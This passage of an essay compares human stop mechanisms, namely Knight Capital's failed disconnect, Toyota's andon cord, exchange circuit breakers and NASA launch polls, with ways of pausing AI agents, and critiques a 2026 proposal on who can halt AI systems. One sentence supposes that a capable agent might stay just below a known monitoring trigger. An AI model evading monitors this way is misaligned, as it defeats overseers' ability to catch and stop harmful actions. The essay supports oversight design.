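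The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, before anyone understood the fault, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old code on those servers too.

Knight was losing about $600 million an hour. Even if disconnecting had cost $10 million an hour (an invented figure), the threshold for doing it would have been a chance of under 2% that the fault was real. Staff who could see millions of dollars in unexplained trades surely had reason to put the chance higher than that. Disconnecting was also in Knight's own interest, since the losses took it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

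The SEC concluded that Knight had no procedure for halting its order system when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Its order does not establish whether anyone proposed disconnecting the system sooner. Still, Knight is a strong counterexample to the idea that making developers pay for harm is enough to make them stop quickly.

### The stop cord at Toyota

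At Toyota, whoever sees a problem acts first by pulling the andon cord, which turns on a light and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving to the next fixed position, the end of a work cycle, which is usually 5 to 30 seconds away. If the leader and the worker fix the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, the line stops at that position. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) describes this process, and Toyota UK's *Andon* confirms it in a reply to a reader.

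The Lean Enterprise Institute notes that stopping at a fixed position also lets other workers finish their tasks, since breaking off halfway could cause new errors. Only one segment of the line stops, and small stocks of part-built cars keep the next segment supplied for a while.

The worker only has to decide that she needs help. The leader must then solve the problem before time runs out, much as OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires staff to show that an alarm is false. An AI company could copy the fixed stopping position by pausing an agent between steps, at a point where staff can resume its work. It would still need to block destructive commands automatically.

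How often workers pull the cord depends heavily on management. In 2007, workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it about 2,000 times a week. At a new Ford plant in Dearborn, Michigan, with similar equipment, workers pulled it twice a week. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Jeff Liker, who studies Toyota, told Lean Blog that Ford had created team leader jobs to respond to the cord, but its finance department then warned that it might cut those jobs if they did not prove their worth. The two plants differed in other ways too, but Ford's probably did not have a thousand times fewer problems.

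### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

US stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to choose between a panic and an unpopular halt while the market is falling. The exchanges agreed to do this after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

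The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes several attempts to find the right trigger for halting stock trading. The first halt came on 27 October 1997, when the Dow Jones index was down only 4.54%. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Prices kept dropping after trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market early. Regulators and exchanges agreed that these halts had been unjustified, and in 1998 they raised the lowest trigger to 10%. In May 2010, prices fell by about 9% and recovered within minutes, without setting off a halt. The exchanges then lowered the trigger to 7%.

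An announced trigger can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market whose traders know a halt is near. Prices swing more sharply as they approach the trigger, which makes the halt more likely, and the paper's data support the model. China in January 2016 looked like an extreme case. Its exchanges paused trading after a 5% fall and closed for the day after a 7% fall (Fortune, *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week*, 2020). The market closed early twice within four days, and the regulator suspended the system because it was doing more harm than good, according to FinanceAsia's *China suspends circuit-breaker amid market madness*.

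American evidence is more encouraging. Trading halted four times in March 2020, and the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. It found no sign that selling sped up as the market neared the 7% or 13% triggers. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, also found that traders held back just before the halts. In both cases exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without a halt. China's triggers may have worked worse because they were so close together. After the first pause, investors had good reason to sell before the second trigger closed the market.

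An AI developer that sets automatic triggers should therefore begin with a short pause, leave a wide gap before the next stage, and expect to get the numbers wrong at first. A capable agent, like a human attacker, might also stay just below any trigger it knew about.

### The single "no-go" before a launch

About five minutes before a launch, NASA's launch manager polls the responsible officials, and each must answer "Go" before the final countdown can begin. Under NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), nobody can waive a mandatory safety condition after that point. Any one of the officials can hold the rocket without persuading the others.

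Decision-makers have fewer options as a launch approaches. Until 31 seconds before a Space Shuttle launch, one test director handled spoken requests to hold the countdown, according to NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*. After that, nobody could pause the countdown, and anyone who pressed a hold switch cut off the launch.

*§ 450.157* of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires commercial launch operators to define in writing, by name or job title, who may issue hold, go/no-go and abort commands. Those people must also have direct access to the safety information they need. AI companies' published frameworks contain nothing this specific about live models.

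The poll suits decisions to release or restore a model, because the system stays off until everyone agrees. It would work badly as a condition for keeping a service running. If ten people vote and each has an independent 5% chance of raising a groundless objection, at least one will raise one about 40% of the time. That may be tolerable before a restart, but hospitals could not rely on a model that faced such a vote every hour.

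### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

Even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms if real danger is rare. For example, an AI company's customers might run a million agent tasks, 100 of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 of those but also flags 1% of the harmless tasks would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. On the earlier figures, that rate is too low to justify halting the whole service but high enough to justify pausing the flagged agent.

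Too many alarms can lead staff to ignore them, and Knight's unread e-mails show the risk of sending messages that nobody is responsible for reading. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alarms, but more real incidents would be missed. Where possible, it is better to follow Toyota and let staff raise an alarm without necessarily stopping work. Its Georgetown plant could cope with 2,000 cord pulls a week because most of them never stopped the line.

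Punishing mistakes can make people too cautious as well as too slow. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. An engineer who expects blame only for incidents she missed might similarly halt everything and harm her customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, regardless of the outcome. They warn against treating the number of halts as a score, since frequent halts could mean either careful supervision or poor control earlier on.

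### What *Who Can Say No?* proposes

In the same October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues try to give outsiders a way to check a company's power to stop. They want AI developers, and the organisations that fund, regulate or use their models, to answer publicly who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer should include a named decision owner, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, and a company that has never tested its stop should say so.

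They also want each developer to publish two durations for every new generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents the team fixed beforehand. A growing gap would suggest that a company is starting new models before it has dealt with problems in the old ones. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building, and they acknowledge that a long review can still be a bad one. The developer would announce in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

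A company could publish all this without waiting for competitors or revealing how its models work. Binding powers would come later, first through a contract letting an outside supervisor stop certain actions, then through law. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect customers to prefer developers that can give good answers, but concede that the first company to publish gains nothing if buyers and investors do not ask.

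The proposal for tested stops is the strongest part. A drill might have shown Knight's staff that they had no procedure for disconnecting. But the paper contains no trial or comparison showing that companies that publish these answers stop sooner or have fewer incidents. Its main support is a collection of fifty older safeguards, including referees, bank supervisors and launch polls, which Rosenbacke and colleagues chose as illustrations. They say these are not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. They also describe the andon cord as something any worker can pull to stop the whole factory, but omit the delay and the team leader that make it workable. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

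The two published times would help a board or regulator judge whether a developer is moving too fast, but they would not help an engineer decide at 2 a.m. whether to halt. The paper also doesn't say how likely a danger must be before someone should stop. It requires a named person, not just a job title, which fits poorly with a rota that changes every few hours. The launch rule accepts either a name or a job title. An AI company could publish the job title that holds each power and record the name of the person on duty who used it or decided not to.
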